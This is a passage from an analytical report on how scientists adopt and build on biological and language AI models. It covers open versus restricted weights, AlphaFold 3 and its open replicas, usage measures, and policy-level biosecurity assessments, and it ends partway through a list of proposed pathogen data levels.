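Most papers that cite a model don't adopt one. Over the latest five years, 26 papers cited a model for every 10 that adopted one, so citation counts overstated adoption by 160%. The gap seems smaller for AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson classed about 68% of the papers citing it as using it in their methods, which implies an overstatement of about 47%. Citation counts also exclude some use, such as work that companies never publish and predictions that scientists look up without citing anything.

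Software makes mistakes when it sorts citations, and the mistakes matter most for customisation because it is rare. In 2024, 0.3% of all publications customised a model, while about 3.6% cited or used one without changing it. If the software wrongly counted 5% of that larger group as customising a model, customisation would look 60% more common than it is. Trišović and colleagues therefore checked samples by hand and corrected for the errors. Without the correction, they would have overstated customisation by 124%.

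Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40% of adoptions and closed models in 18%. This is consistent with open weights encouraging adaptation, but part of the gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of model in each group. Many of the open models classify images, and scientists often retrain those on their own pictures, whereas a large language model behind a company's interface can often take on a new task from written instructions alone.

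The 78% is also no higher than the supply of models would suggest. Of the 1,629 models, 48% had open weights and 8.6% were available only through an interface, so about 85% of the models that outsiders could definitely use were open. Scientists may therefore have adopted open models mainly because most of the available ones were open.

Biologists customise models less than most scientists do. Open models made up 85% of adoptions in biology, but only 24% of adopters changed the weights, and in chemistry only 13% did. AlphaFold 2 accounted for 41% of adoptions in biology and 56% in chemistry, and most people use it as it is. Some of its users may only have looked up structures in its database, which the classifier would probably count as using the model.

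### The shift between open and closed language models

At the end of the period, from 2020 through 2023, use of closed models without customisation grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models. Over three years, those rates amount to a roughly 140-fold increase for closed models and slightly less than a doubling for open ones, though closed models started from a very low base. Trišović and colleagues attribute much of the growth to language models with more than 100 billion weights.

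More recent data show open language models gaining ground. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for generative language models that scientists had used as research tools or studied between January 2023 and June 2026. The search excluded statements that authors had used a chatbot to help write the paper. Papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, are the most informative group, because authors who compare many families haven't had to choose one.

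In the first half of 2026, open-weight families accounted for 44% of these single-family papers. GPT's share had fallen from 81% in 2023 to 44%. Qwen reached 22%, and Chinese families, including Qwen, made up about three fifths of the open-weight choices. Meta's Llama, the main American alternative, fell from 12% in 2025 to under 9%.

Chinese institutions also account for much of the growth in the use of open-weight models. Among the papers whose authors' countries Dunivin could identify, the open-weight share rose by 23 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed about 10 of those points, though they made up a quarter of the 2026 sample. After adjustment for date and field, 37% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Other open models were used in 15% of papers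 from Chinese institutions and 18.5% of papers with no visible link to China.

Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to open models on principle. If they were, scientists at Chinese institutions should also favour Llama, and they don't. This is a good argument about motives, but it doesn't show that open weights were unimportant. Qwen may have spread partly because laboratories could run it cheaply on their own computers, and the study can't separate that effect from the effects of price, performance or language. The geographic results are also less certain than the overall share, because Dunivin could identify a country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers using Qwen.

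The rise of Qwen and the earlier rise of closed models are weak evidence about protein models. Dunivin counted only generative language models, and just 2.3% of the single-family papers were mainly about biochemistry, genetics or molecular biology.

### ESM-2, RFdiffusion and Evo 2

ESM-2, a protein language model that Facebook's AI laboratory released in 2022, shows that an open biological model can stay in use for years. It was trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. *AI for Biologists*, a review from November 2026, still uses it as the main example of how protein language models work. Facebook's *ESM-2* page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face recorded 2.1 million downloads of one version in a single month in mid-2026.

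That figure can't mean two million scientists, since all of EMBL-EBI's resources together have about 520,000 direct users a year. Much of it probably comes from programs that fetch the file again each time they run.

*A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* (Yang, Yu and Zheng, 2025) covers about 100 papers on the ESM models. Some scientists run a model directly, for example to predict a structure, and others fine-tune it, according to HEP Journals' summary of the survey (2026). In a third technique, scientists extract the list of numbers a model uses to represent a protein, then train a second, usually smaller model on those numbers for their own task.

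Trišović and colleagues would count this third technique as use, because ESM's own weights stay the same. Their 24% figure for biology therefore understates how often scientists build something new on a released model. The technique also works at large scale. Biohub's *ESMC* describes ESMFold2, a new structure predictor trained on top of a newer ESM model with 6 billion fixed weights.

ESM's developers have changed employers, while the old weights have stayed available. The team left Facebook and founded a company, EvolutionaryScale. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, later recruited them, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). The team produced ESM Cambrian, a successor to ESM-2, in 2024, and Biohub included it in a larger open release in 2026, according to the references in *Protein contacts are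 already in the attention* (2026).

Scientists kept using ESM-2 after its successor appeared. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) used both generations, and *AbTune*, from July 2026, fine-tuned four sizes of ESM-2 for antibody work. The smaller versions of ESM-2 may be good enough for many laboratories. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* fitted five of them, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, to 31 sets of laboratory measurements on mutated proteins. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, which takes much less computing than retraining the whole model.

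New versions of RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, have followed more quickly. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released the first in 2023. To design an enzyme with it, users had to describe the part that does the chemistry in terms of whole amino acids. The second version, released in September 2025, lets them specify individual atoms, according to Rosetta Commons' *RFdiffusion2 is Now Available On GitHub* (2025). A third followed within three months. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) reports a tenfold gain in speed over an earlier version.

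Measures of a model's use can differ widely, as they do for Evo 2. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released this DNA model in February 2025 after training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). About a year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reported more than 88,000 downloads from GitHub and 100,000 from Hugging Face, but just over 200 papers citing the preprint. Some of those papers were reviews or comparisons with other models.

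Downloading Evo 2 is much easier than running it. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of DNA models, included the original Evo but left out Evo 2 because its largest version needs top-end NVIDIA processors. Some groups have still adapted it successfully. The Arc Institute fine-tuned it on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, then used it to design 285 new ones, of which 16 worked. Another group trained a small model, Evo2HiC, to reproduce what the group needed from Evo 2, which cut the time and memory for its task about 500-fold.

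### Corrections, new versions and copies

ESM-2's weights have not changed since its release, whatever UniProt has added or removed, whereas curators correct an archive in place. To improve on ESM-2, the developers trained a new model, which processed 6.2 trillion amino acids in training, compared with 1 trillion for ESM-2. A laboratory that wants the improvement has to switch models and redo any fine-tuning.

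A lack of updates harms a model less than it would harm an archive. An archive frozen in 2022 would have no entry for a protein discovered in 2026, but ESM-2 can still score a mutation in that protein. An unchanged model also lets a laboratory repeat an old analysis exactly.

Running old weights depends on software that someone has to maintain. *GENEB* had to leave out several DNA models with published weights. One set of weights appeared to be corrupted, another model did not run, and a third failed because its software libraries had conflicting versions. Some of these releases may never have worked for outsiders. The wider problem, according to *Genome-Factory* (2025), is that each DNA model needs its own software setup. An archive pays staff to fix such faults, but a laboratory has little reason to fix them once it has published its paper.

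A popular model grows in the sense that other people make new models from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

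Laufer and colleagues found that a descendant model's description was, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of descendants had descriptions with automatically generated text. UniProt's curators, by contrast, add notes as evidence accumulates. About 15% of descendants also had a different licence from their parent, usually with looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence. The site holds mainly language and image models, so biological models may follow different patterns.

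Most released models have almost no fine-tuned versions. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models receiving 80% of them. Evidence from AlphaFold 2 or ESM-2 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical release will achieve. Data archives also have popular and unpopular entries, but EMBL-EBI's valuations cover all of its resources together, while studies of models tend to focus on successful ones.

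### Crediting a descendant to its parent

*EvoNB_2*, released by Dannyang on Hugging Face, is a version of ESM-2 fine-tuned on about 7.66 million sequences of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It had 10 downloads in a month. If a user designed a treatment with it, the resulting paper might cite EvoNB_2 without mentioning ESM-2.

A family tree of models could show that a treatment was developed from ESM-2, but not how much of the treatment's value to credit to ESM-2. Suppose the treatment is worth £1 million, and a developer starting from a different protein model would have produced one worth £900,000. The release of ESM-2 then added £100,000. Crediting ESM-2 with the full £1 million would repeat Battelle's mistake with the genomics industry. An economist valuing UniProt could also count the same £1 million, because ESM-2 was trained on sequences from UniProt.

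Code comparisons and download counts miss some links between models. RFdiffusion3 shares no code with the two earlier versions, so software that compares code would not connect them, though the developers of RFdiffusion3 presumably learned a lot from the first two. Scientists who use Evo2HiC don't need to download Evo 2, so their work will not appear in Evo 2's download count.

People also build databases and tools from archives such as EMBL-EBI's, but many of these keep fetching new data from the archives, so EMBL-EBI can see some of the traffic in its web logs and survey the people responsible. A fine-tuned model needs nothing more from the original developer, so it can run for years on a university's computers without that developer knowing.

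Each of the available measures therefore has errors in both directions.

| Measure | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Papers that only mention the model | Unpublished work, and use that authors don't cite |
| Downloads | Programs that fetch the same file repeatedly | Copies that people keep or share among themselves |
| Recorded descendants | Compressed copies that do nothing new | Private models, and public ones that don't name their parent |

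Tracking use over time is even harder. Bhandari and colleagues found that Hugging Face gives only a running total of a model's downloads, so they began recording the totals daily in September 2024. For older models, nobody outside the company can tell from downloads when interest peaked.

### How quickly models go out of use

Trišović and colleagues found that the average model scientists adopted was 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry, 4.0 in biology and 6.0 in physics. This suggests that weights do not lose their value as soon as a better model appears. The researchers regard the use of older models as a missed opportunity, because newer models are more capable. They also found that papers using larger models received more citations, but well-funded laboratories might both use larger models and attract more citations.

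*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) counted the papers that adopted each of 62 language models every year up to 2025. Use typically rose, peaked and then fell. For each year later that a model was released, its time to peak was 27% shorter and its lifespan, the time during which use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last less than half as long. The year of release predicted lifespan better than whether the weights were open did.

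| Year of release | Average age at peak use (years) | Implied date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 2023.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 2023.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 2023.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2024.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 2024.5 |

Adding each age to the year of release shows that all five groups peaked within about 18 months of one another. The much better models that followed ChatGPT may have displaced the older ones all at once. Alternatively, the index of papers may have been incomplete for the latest years, which would make the use of every model seem to fall. Trišović and colleagues had found this problem in the same index, where delays left 2024 with fewer publications than 2023. In either case, lifespans will not necessarily keep shrinking by 23% a year.

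The evidence on models from 2023 is especially thin. Each has only three yearly counts, and Trišović estimated the peaks by fitting a type of curve that can pass exactly through any three points. The trend remained when Trišović excluded the youngest models, but that check doesn't rule out a single wave of replacement.

Even if most models fall out of use quickly, the models that papers use can still be old on average. If 60 papers in one year use the same five-year-old model and 40 papers use ten models released that year, the average model age per paper is three years, though ten of the eleven models are new. Scientists may abandon all ten by the following year. Trišović and colleagues averaged over adoptions, so popular models dominate their result, while the study of lifespans gave each model equal weight. Trišović and colleagues also included many image models, some of which scientists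 have used since the mid-2010s.

Biology seems to follow this pattern: a few models last and many get little use. In papers from 2023 and 2024, AlphaFold 2 accounted for 48% of biology adoptions and AlphaFold 3 for 4%, though AlphaFold 3 came out only in May 2024, with tight restrictions. Nobody has estimated how long biological models as a group stay in use. AlphaFold 2 and ESM-2 are well documented partly because they lasted.

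AlphaFold 2 has also stayed in use partly because its predicted structures are stored in a database. A biologist who looks up a structure there probably counts as a user of the 2021 model. She can keep doing this for as long as EMBL-EBI maintains the database, even if nobody runs the weights again.

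## AlphaFold 3 and the open models that copied it

AlphaFold 3 provides a rough test of whether restricted access to a biological model serves science as well as open weights do. Google DeepMind offered the model only through a website for six months, then gave the weights to approved non-commercial users. Meanwhile, other groups built open models of the same kind, which companies could use too.

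### Six months behind a website

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. When they announced the model in May 2024, Isomorphic had full access and the right to use it commercially, while everyone else could use it only through a website called AlphaFold Server.

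More than 1,050 scientists endorsed *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), a letter to the editors of *Nature* complaining that the server allowed only ten predictions a day. That was too few to check the claims in the AlphaFold 3 paper or to use the model on a large scale. The server also did not accept new drug-like molecules, although the paper's central claims included predicting how these bind to proteins. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper did include pseudocode, a written outline of the calculation, but Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning it into a working program would take months.

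After the first 500 signatures, DeepMind promised to release the weights for academic use within six months. It also raised the daily limit to 20. *Nature* replied in an editorial that its editors could decide when a paper needed to come with code. Critics were not satisfied. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, pointed out that DeepMind's promise, made in a post on X, was not binding.

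DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, as promised, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Users may not use the model commercially or fine-tune it. According to the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, they also may not pass the weights to other organisations or train a similar model on its predictions. Each copy of the weights contains a unique identifier that would help Google trace a leak.

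### The copies

By then other groups had begun to release their own versions.

| Date | Model and developer | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | A website for non-commercial use |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, Chai Discovery | A model they could download |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Code, and weights for approved non-commercial users |
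| November 2024 | Boltz-1, MIT | Code, weights and training data for any use |
| By January 2025 | Protenix, ByteDance | A model they could download |
| June 2025 | Boltz-2, MIT | Code, weights and training data for any use |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3 preview, OpenFold | Code and weights for any use |
| March 2026 | OpenFold3 update, OpenFold | An improved model and the training data |

Academics gained access to AlphaFold 3's weights and to Boltz-1 in the same month. Companies got only Boltz-1, which MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* describes as the first fully open, commercially usable model of AlphaFold 3's quality.

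The evidence that Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 was partly indirect. Its developers compared it with Chai-1 on proteins from the 2022 CASP contest. Boltz-1 acceptably predicted how two proteins fit together in 83% of cases, against 76% for Chai-1. The developers concluded that Boltz-1 matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". That conclusion holds only if Chai-1 was as good as AlphaFold 3 on the same tasks. Still, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported in February 2026 that such models had come close to matching AlphaFold 3. OpenFold progressed more slowly, and the OpenFold Consortium listed full parity as work still to do when it released its preview.

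Boltz-2 predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not. A chemist choosing which of 1,000 molecules to make needs this prediction as well as the likely position of each molecule on the protein. Boltz-2 approaches the accuracy of the usual physics-based simulations and is about 1,000 times faster, according to LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* (2026). DeepMind's restrictions therefore led to a model that does more than copy AlphaFold 3, though the MIT group might have built Boltz-2 even if AlphaFold 3 had been open.

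More open models followed. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* lets users run seven of them with the same software, including Boltz-2, OpenFold3, Protenix and Chai-1, which now has a permissive licence. ByteDance's download site for Protenix was down when the developers assembled the package, so they used someone else's copy and checked that it was identical. The package omits AlphaFold 3's weights because Google's terms forbid sharing them.

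### What each form of access allows

The main differences concern who may use the model and what they may do with it.

| | AlphaFold Server | AlphaFold 3 weights | Boltz-2 or OpenFold3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | No | No | Yes |
| Private data | User must send them to Google | Stay on the user's computers | Stay on the user's computers |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Large batches | No, 10 a day at first and then 20 | Yes, with enough processors | Yes, with enough processors |
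| Small molecules | A limited set | Any the user describes | Any the user describes |
| Checking of results | A few predictions at a time | Thousands of predictions | Thousands of predictions, and training the model again |

A search for drugs against CDK2, an enzyme that helps to control cell division, shows why batch size matters. Aspuru-Guzik's *Computational outputs for: Discovery of Nanomolar CDK2 Inhibitors Using Boltz-2* includes predictions for 10,000 possible molecules. The researchers made 57 compounds and found some that block the enzyme at very low concentrations. At 20 predictions a day, those 10,000 predictions would have taken 500 days on AlphaFold Server, even if the server had accepted the molecules. An academic laboratory could have run them with AlphaFold 3's weights, but would have needed another tool to predict how strongly each molecule binds.

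AlphaFold Server is a poor guide to hosted access in general, because its limits are mostly DeepMind's choices. In June 2026 Boltz, the company founded by the developers of the Boltz models, opened a hosted service for people and AI agents. Businesses may use it, and prices start at $0.025 a prediction. At that rate, 10,000 predictions would cost $250, which Boltz says is cheaper than running its open models yourself.

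*Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test of the service on eight compounds, which took about three and a half minutes and cost about $0.10. The recommended filters discarded several of the most drug-like compounds before the model had scored them. Users who run the weights themselves have to choose their own settings, which takes more skill but makes a filtering step like this harder to overlook.

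The low price may depend on open weights. Companies such as Tamarind Bio and Rowan also rent out open models, so a host that charged $5 for a Boltz-2 prediction would quickly lose customers. The sole owner of a closed model has no such competition to limit its price. Anyone comparing hosted access with weights should therefore check whether the hosted model can also be downloaded. If it can, some of the benefit of the cheap hosted service comes from the open release.

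### How many people use them

*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold Server had made more than 8 million predictions for "thousands of researchers" by November 2025. That is about 14,000 a day since its launch, and 700 people could make that many if each used a daily limit of 20 in full. The AlphaFold Database's 3 million users are not a fair comparison, because the database had been open for almost three years longer.

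*Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports more than 5 million downloads and about 100,000 users for Boltz's models. That is about 50 downloads per user, so many must be repeats. The user count comes from Boltz, which was raising money at the time. Even if it is several times too high, Boltz probably reaches more people than AlphaFold Server, though the server's reported "thousands" of users is too vague for a proper comparison.

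Part of the difference must come from drug companies, which aren't allowed to use AlphaFold Server. In *Science at the speed of inference*, published by a16z, one of Boltz's investors, Boltz's founders say that scientists at all of the 20 largest drug companies use their models. These figures show that opening a model to companies brings in many users, but not whether academics do more with open weights than with AlphaFold 3's restricted ones.

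No study has compared the research produced under each form of access. The economic studies of AlphaFold cover AlphaFold 2, and the CDK2 project is a single success with no comparison group. Measuring the effect of restricting AlphaFold 3 would require estimating how many such projects started late or never started because a laboratory had access only to the server.

### Who pays for an open copy

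OpenFold3 was expensive because its developers had to recreate training data that DeepMind had not released, including a large set of AlphaFold 2 predictions and far more alignments of related sequences than AlphaFold 2 had needed. AlQuraishi, who leads OpenFold, estimates that about $15 million of the project's $17 million in computing went into creating the dataset.

Drug companies are among the donors. Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models* names Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk, Bayer, Roche and UCB as members of the OpenFold consortium. The computing came from many sources, so the companies did not each pay an equal share of about $460,000. According to Understanding AI, their main motive was to avoid depending on Google.

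In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the training data, so another group can now train a similar model without spending the $15 million again. The data may be worth much more to a rival developer than the finished weights. This release is also closer to those valued in the archive studies, because people can search, check and reuse the data. But nobody has promised to curate the data, and OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3 Training Data* lists the update frequency as "Never".

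Like an archive, Boltz-1 was partly paid for with public money. Its developers thank the US Department of Energy for computing, and their other funders included the National Science Foundation, a US defence agency and cancer charities. Genesis Therapeutics, a drug-discovery company, contributed engineering and computing. Despite the public funding, nobody had committed to keep improving the released model in public.

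In January 2026 the developers launched a company, also called Boltz, which said it would keep its models open and sell services around them. In June it released its first proprietary models, BoltzMol-1 for finding small molecules and BoltzProt-1 for designing proteins. BoltzMol-1 is built around a version of Boltz-2 that the company adapted for drug searches. Six of the 20 largest drug companies now pay for the platform, and in November Boltz raised $110 million, as Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) reports.

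Nexithon Technologies sees the free models as a way to find customers. If so, the developers got a private return from openness that archives don't usually get, and other developers might release weights for the same reason. The company behind Boltz-2 can't recall the copies its customers have, so they can still go back to that model. This limits what the company can charge for newer models, but only while Boltz-2 remains nearly as good.

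### Open weights and private data

Drug companies have measured hundreds of thousands of unpublished protein structures, according to Understanding AI, so their private collections may rival the Protein Data Bank in size. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own structures may get a much better model for the proteins and drugs it works on. The licences of Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 allow such fine-tuning and don't require the company to share the resulting model.

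Some companies are pooling their data through Apheris, a member of OpenFold, which is building a version of OpenFold3 by federated fine-tuning. Each company trains the model on its own computers and shares the changes to the weights but not the structures. Only companies that contribute data will receive the finished model, so AlQuraishi's academic colleagues, whose work made it possible, will have only the ordinary OpenFold3.

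Suppose the open model finds a promising drug in 20% of projects and the private version does so in 30%. Every company can use the open model for free, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others. Only companies with private data get the extra ten percentage points, and they can charge more for the resulting drugs while their patents last. Patients also gain if more useful drugs reach them. A social rate of return would include the gains to both companies and patients, but a government that pays for open weights may care how much of the return goes to companies.

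Users of the Protein Data Bank keep adding to it because journals require them to deposit their structures. Open weights have no such rule, and a company that improves a model usually has good reasons to keep the improvement secret. A developer could require sharing in the licence, but drug companies might then avoid the model.

Public projects can make up some of the difference by producing new data. For example, OpenBind released an open model in August 2026 with 717 new structures of small molecules bound to proteins (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). But that is a small number compared with what companies hold.

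It is also unclear how much private data matter. Isomorphic's newest system reopened this question in 2026, because outsiders could see that it was very good but couldn't tell why.

### Isomorphic's newer systems stayed closed

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic published a 27-page report on IsoDDE, its drug-design system. On a difficult test of how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins, IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy. It also predicted binding strength better than Boltz-2. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but said that "we know nothing of the details".

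Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, said that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders could not tell how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, who leads Boltz, doubted that the private structures were essential, because his team was making large gains with public data. But Boltz also uses private data. Parts of BoltzMol-1 were trained on licensed measurements of properties such as solubility, according to the press release *Excelra's GOSTAR™ Powers Boltz's AI Models for Drug Discovery* (Business Standard, 2026).

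IsoDDE was still closed in late 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) called it proprietary when announcing a $5 billion funding round on 17 November. Two weeks earlier, its president, Max Jaderberg, had said that the company did not sell access to its models in any form. Drug companies can benefit from IsoDDE only by developing drugs with Isomorphic. Google DeepMind has continued to release some weights under restrictions. Its *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) limits its DNA model to non-commercial organisations, the same restriction it placed on AlphaFold 3.

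Copies of AlphaFold 3 appeared quickly because DeepMind had published a detailed account of how the model worked, and because its main training data came from public archives. Isomorphic has published neither the method nor the data behind IsoDDE. In July 2026, Aureka Research released an open model called OpenDDE. BioAtlas, an online registry of biological models, lists it as an attempt to reproduce proprietary systems like IsoDDE. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE, so they can compare the two models only on tests that Isomorphic chose to report.

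### Strong demand, or a short delay

Supporters of open weights can point to the difficult, expensive work that scientists at MIT, Columbia and several companies did to replace AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind could have released at almost no cost. Drug companies paid for some of this work, and about 100,000 people reportedly use the resulting models. Much of the work would not have happened if a website with a daily limit had met these people's needs.

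The same events suggest that the gain from releasing any one model may be small. Companies waited about six months for a model they could use freely, and academics waited about as long for AlphaFold 3's weights. If open weights for such a model are worth $10 million a month to researchers, they are worth $600 million over five years, but an open release in May 2024 would have added only the six months researchers spent waiting, worth $60 million. AlphaFold Server already met some of the need, which lowers that figure, but an open release might also have saved other groups part of what they spent on copying the model.

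A six-month delay can matter more than this suggests if scientists abandon projects instead of postponing them, as some seem to have done with Celera's genes. A laboratory that switched to another subject in the summer of 2024 may never have returned to the project that needed AlphaFold 3.

The small gain from one release also doesn't show the gain from all of them together. Removing one of the seven open models would do little harm, because its users could switch to another, but removing all seven would leave drug companies with only closed commercial systems. A government deciding whether open models should exist at all has to consider that larger loss, although a developer deciding whether to release its own weights can reasonably ignore it.

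Both views of AlphaFold 3 are therefore partly right. The copies are good evidence that scientists and companies wanted more than the server offered and could replace a well-documented model within months. They are weak evidence about a model like IsoDDE, which could take much longer to replace and whose first open equivalent would therefore be worth more.

### Why this is not a clean experiment

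A comparison of research before and after November 2024 could not separate the effect of AlphaFold 3's weights from that of Boltz-1, because both came out that month. Scientists had also known since May that the weights were coming. Some probably postponed work until the release, which would make AlphaFold Server look less useful, and the weights more useful, than they were.

Comparing AlphaFold 3 with AlphaFold 2 doesn't isolate the effect of AlphaFold 3's terms either. AlphaFold 3 handles different problems, came without a database of 200 million predicted structures, and had open rivals within months. Any of these differences, as well as its terms, could explain its smaller share of use in published biology. Comparing AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-2 has a similar problem, since many people may have chosen Boltz-2 because it predicts binding strength.

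The server's short list of small molecules might allow a better test. From May to November 2024, scientists could use the server to predict how a protein binds to the molecules on the list, but not to others. If restricted access held back research, work on the excluded molecules should have grown more slowly during those months and caught up after the weights and Boltz-1 came out. But DeepMind probably listed common, well-studied molecules, so an economist would need to show that research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates before May 2024. Projects also take much longer than six months to finish and publish, so the economist would have to sort the papers by when the work began.

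## Harms that the archive studies do not count

The archive valuations compare users' gains only with running costs, which are about £110 million a year for EMBL-EBI. Frontier Economics subtracts nothing for the chance that someone will use the data to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. A valuation of open weights that used this method would also put the cost of misuse at zero.

### When the omission is harmless

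For most biological data, zero is close enough. Nobody can start an epidemic with the structure of myoglobin.

The omission also matters little when a funder is deciding whether to keep an existing archive open, because the risk of misuse is about the same either way. Many institutions hold copies of the Protein Data Bank, so closing it would deprive biologists of a useful service without keeping the data from anyone who wanted to misuse them.

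Misuse needs to be counted when a release gives people an ability they would not otherwise have, such as when a laboratory publishes new measurements of how mutations change a human virus, or a developer releases the first model that can design such mutations.

The archive studies count additional research only as a benefit, but it can also cause accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will increase the amount of advanced biological work and bring in poorly equipped laboratories and hobbyists, who may accidentally harm people.

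### The viral proteins that DeepMind left out

DeepMind had to weigh such risks when it built the AlphaFold Database. It left out viral proteins, and Hill and Stein say it did so for safety reasons. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), the company writes that in 2020, before the database opened, it began to explore how its research affects biosecurity.

The database now contains viral proteins anyway, because it has added two of the collections that other people predicted with the open weights. The larger, described in *BFVD*, came from a laboratory at Seoul National University. The other, Viro3D, came from researchers in Glasgow and joined the database in February 2026, according to Grove Lab's *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* presents both as useful for pandemic preparedness. A group at Lund built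 another collection, of nearly 27,000 protein models, because the database lacked viral proteins, according to Lund University's *AI powered viral protein models advance global health research*.

If DeepMind had published only its database, the exclusion would have lasted until someone else trained a comparable model. But it released the weights at the same time, which let any capable laboratory undo the exclusion. The exclusion also made virologists wait for information they couldn't have looked up elsewhere, since more than 62% of the structures in the Seoul collection have little or no similarity to those in existing repositories. No one has estimated how much harm the delay prevented, if any.

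### What assessments of biological models have found

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed how much AI models add to the risk of biological attack. The report considers three kinds of misuse.

| Possible misuse | What the committee found in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing toxins and similar molecules | Existing tools could do it, but the harm would probably be local |
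| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools might predict a few specific features, but scarce data and the complexity of biology limited them |
| Designing a new virus | No tool could do it, and no suitable training data were known to exist |

The finding on new viruses is partly out of date. In August 2026, *Science* published the Arc Institute's research on 16 working viruses designed with AI. The researchers used a natural virus as a template, and the new viruses infect bacteria, not people. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that the developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, two public health researchers at Johns Hopkins, praised this precaution but warned that other developers might not take it.

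Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses move between species, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He writes that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and could help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent a virus "from whole cloth". His claim is compatible with the Arc Institute's result if a design that starts from a natural template doesn't count as an invention. The committee was mainly worried about epidemics in people, and the new viruses don't show that AI can design a virus that would cause one.

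In 2025, RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed individual AI-enabled biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that they found 1,131 tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. They looked at what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they warranted a closer look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source.

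Almost a quarter of the 57 tools received a Red rating, but the share among all biological tools may be much lower, because the researchers chose the 57 partly for being advanced and covering a range of abilities relevant to misuse. If none of the tools they passed over deserved a Red rating, the share would be about 1%. The ratings also rank tools by how urgently someone should examine them, not by how likely they are to cause harm. The index therefore does not yet provide a figure for harm that could be subtracted from a benefit in pounds. Zakaria recommends adding cost-benefit analysis to future assessments.

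### Proposals to restrict some pathogen data

Some researchers would rather control the most dangerous data than the models trained on them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- Level 0, which would include the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions.
- Level 1 would cover the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Predicted structures would count too.
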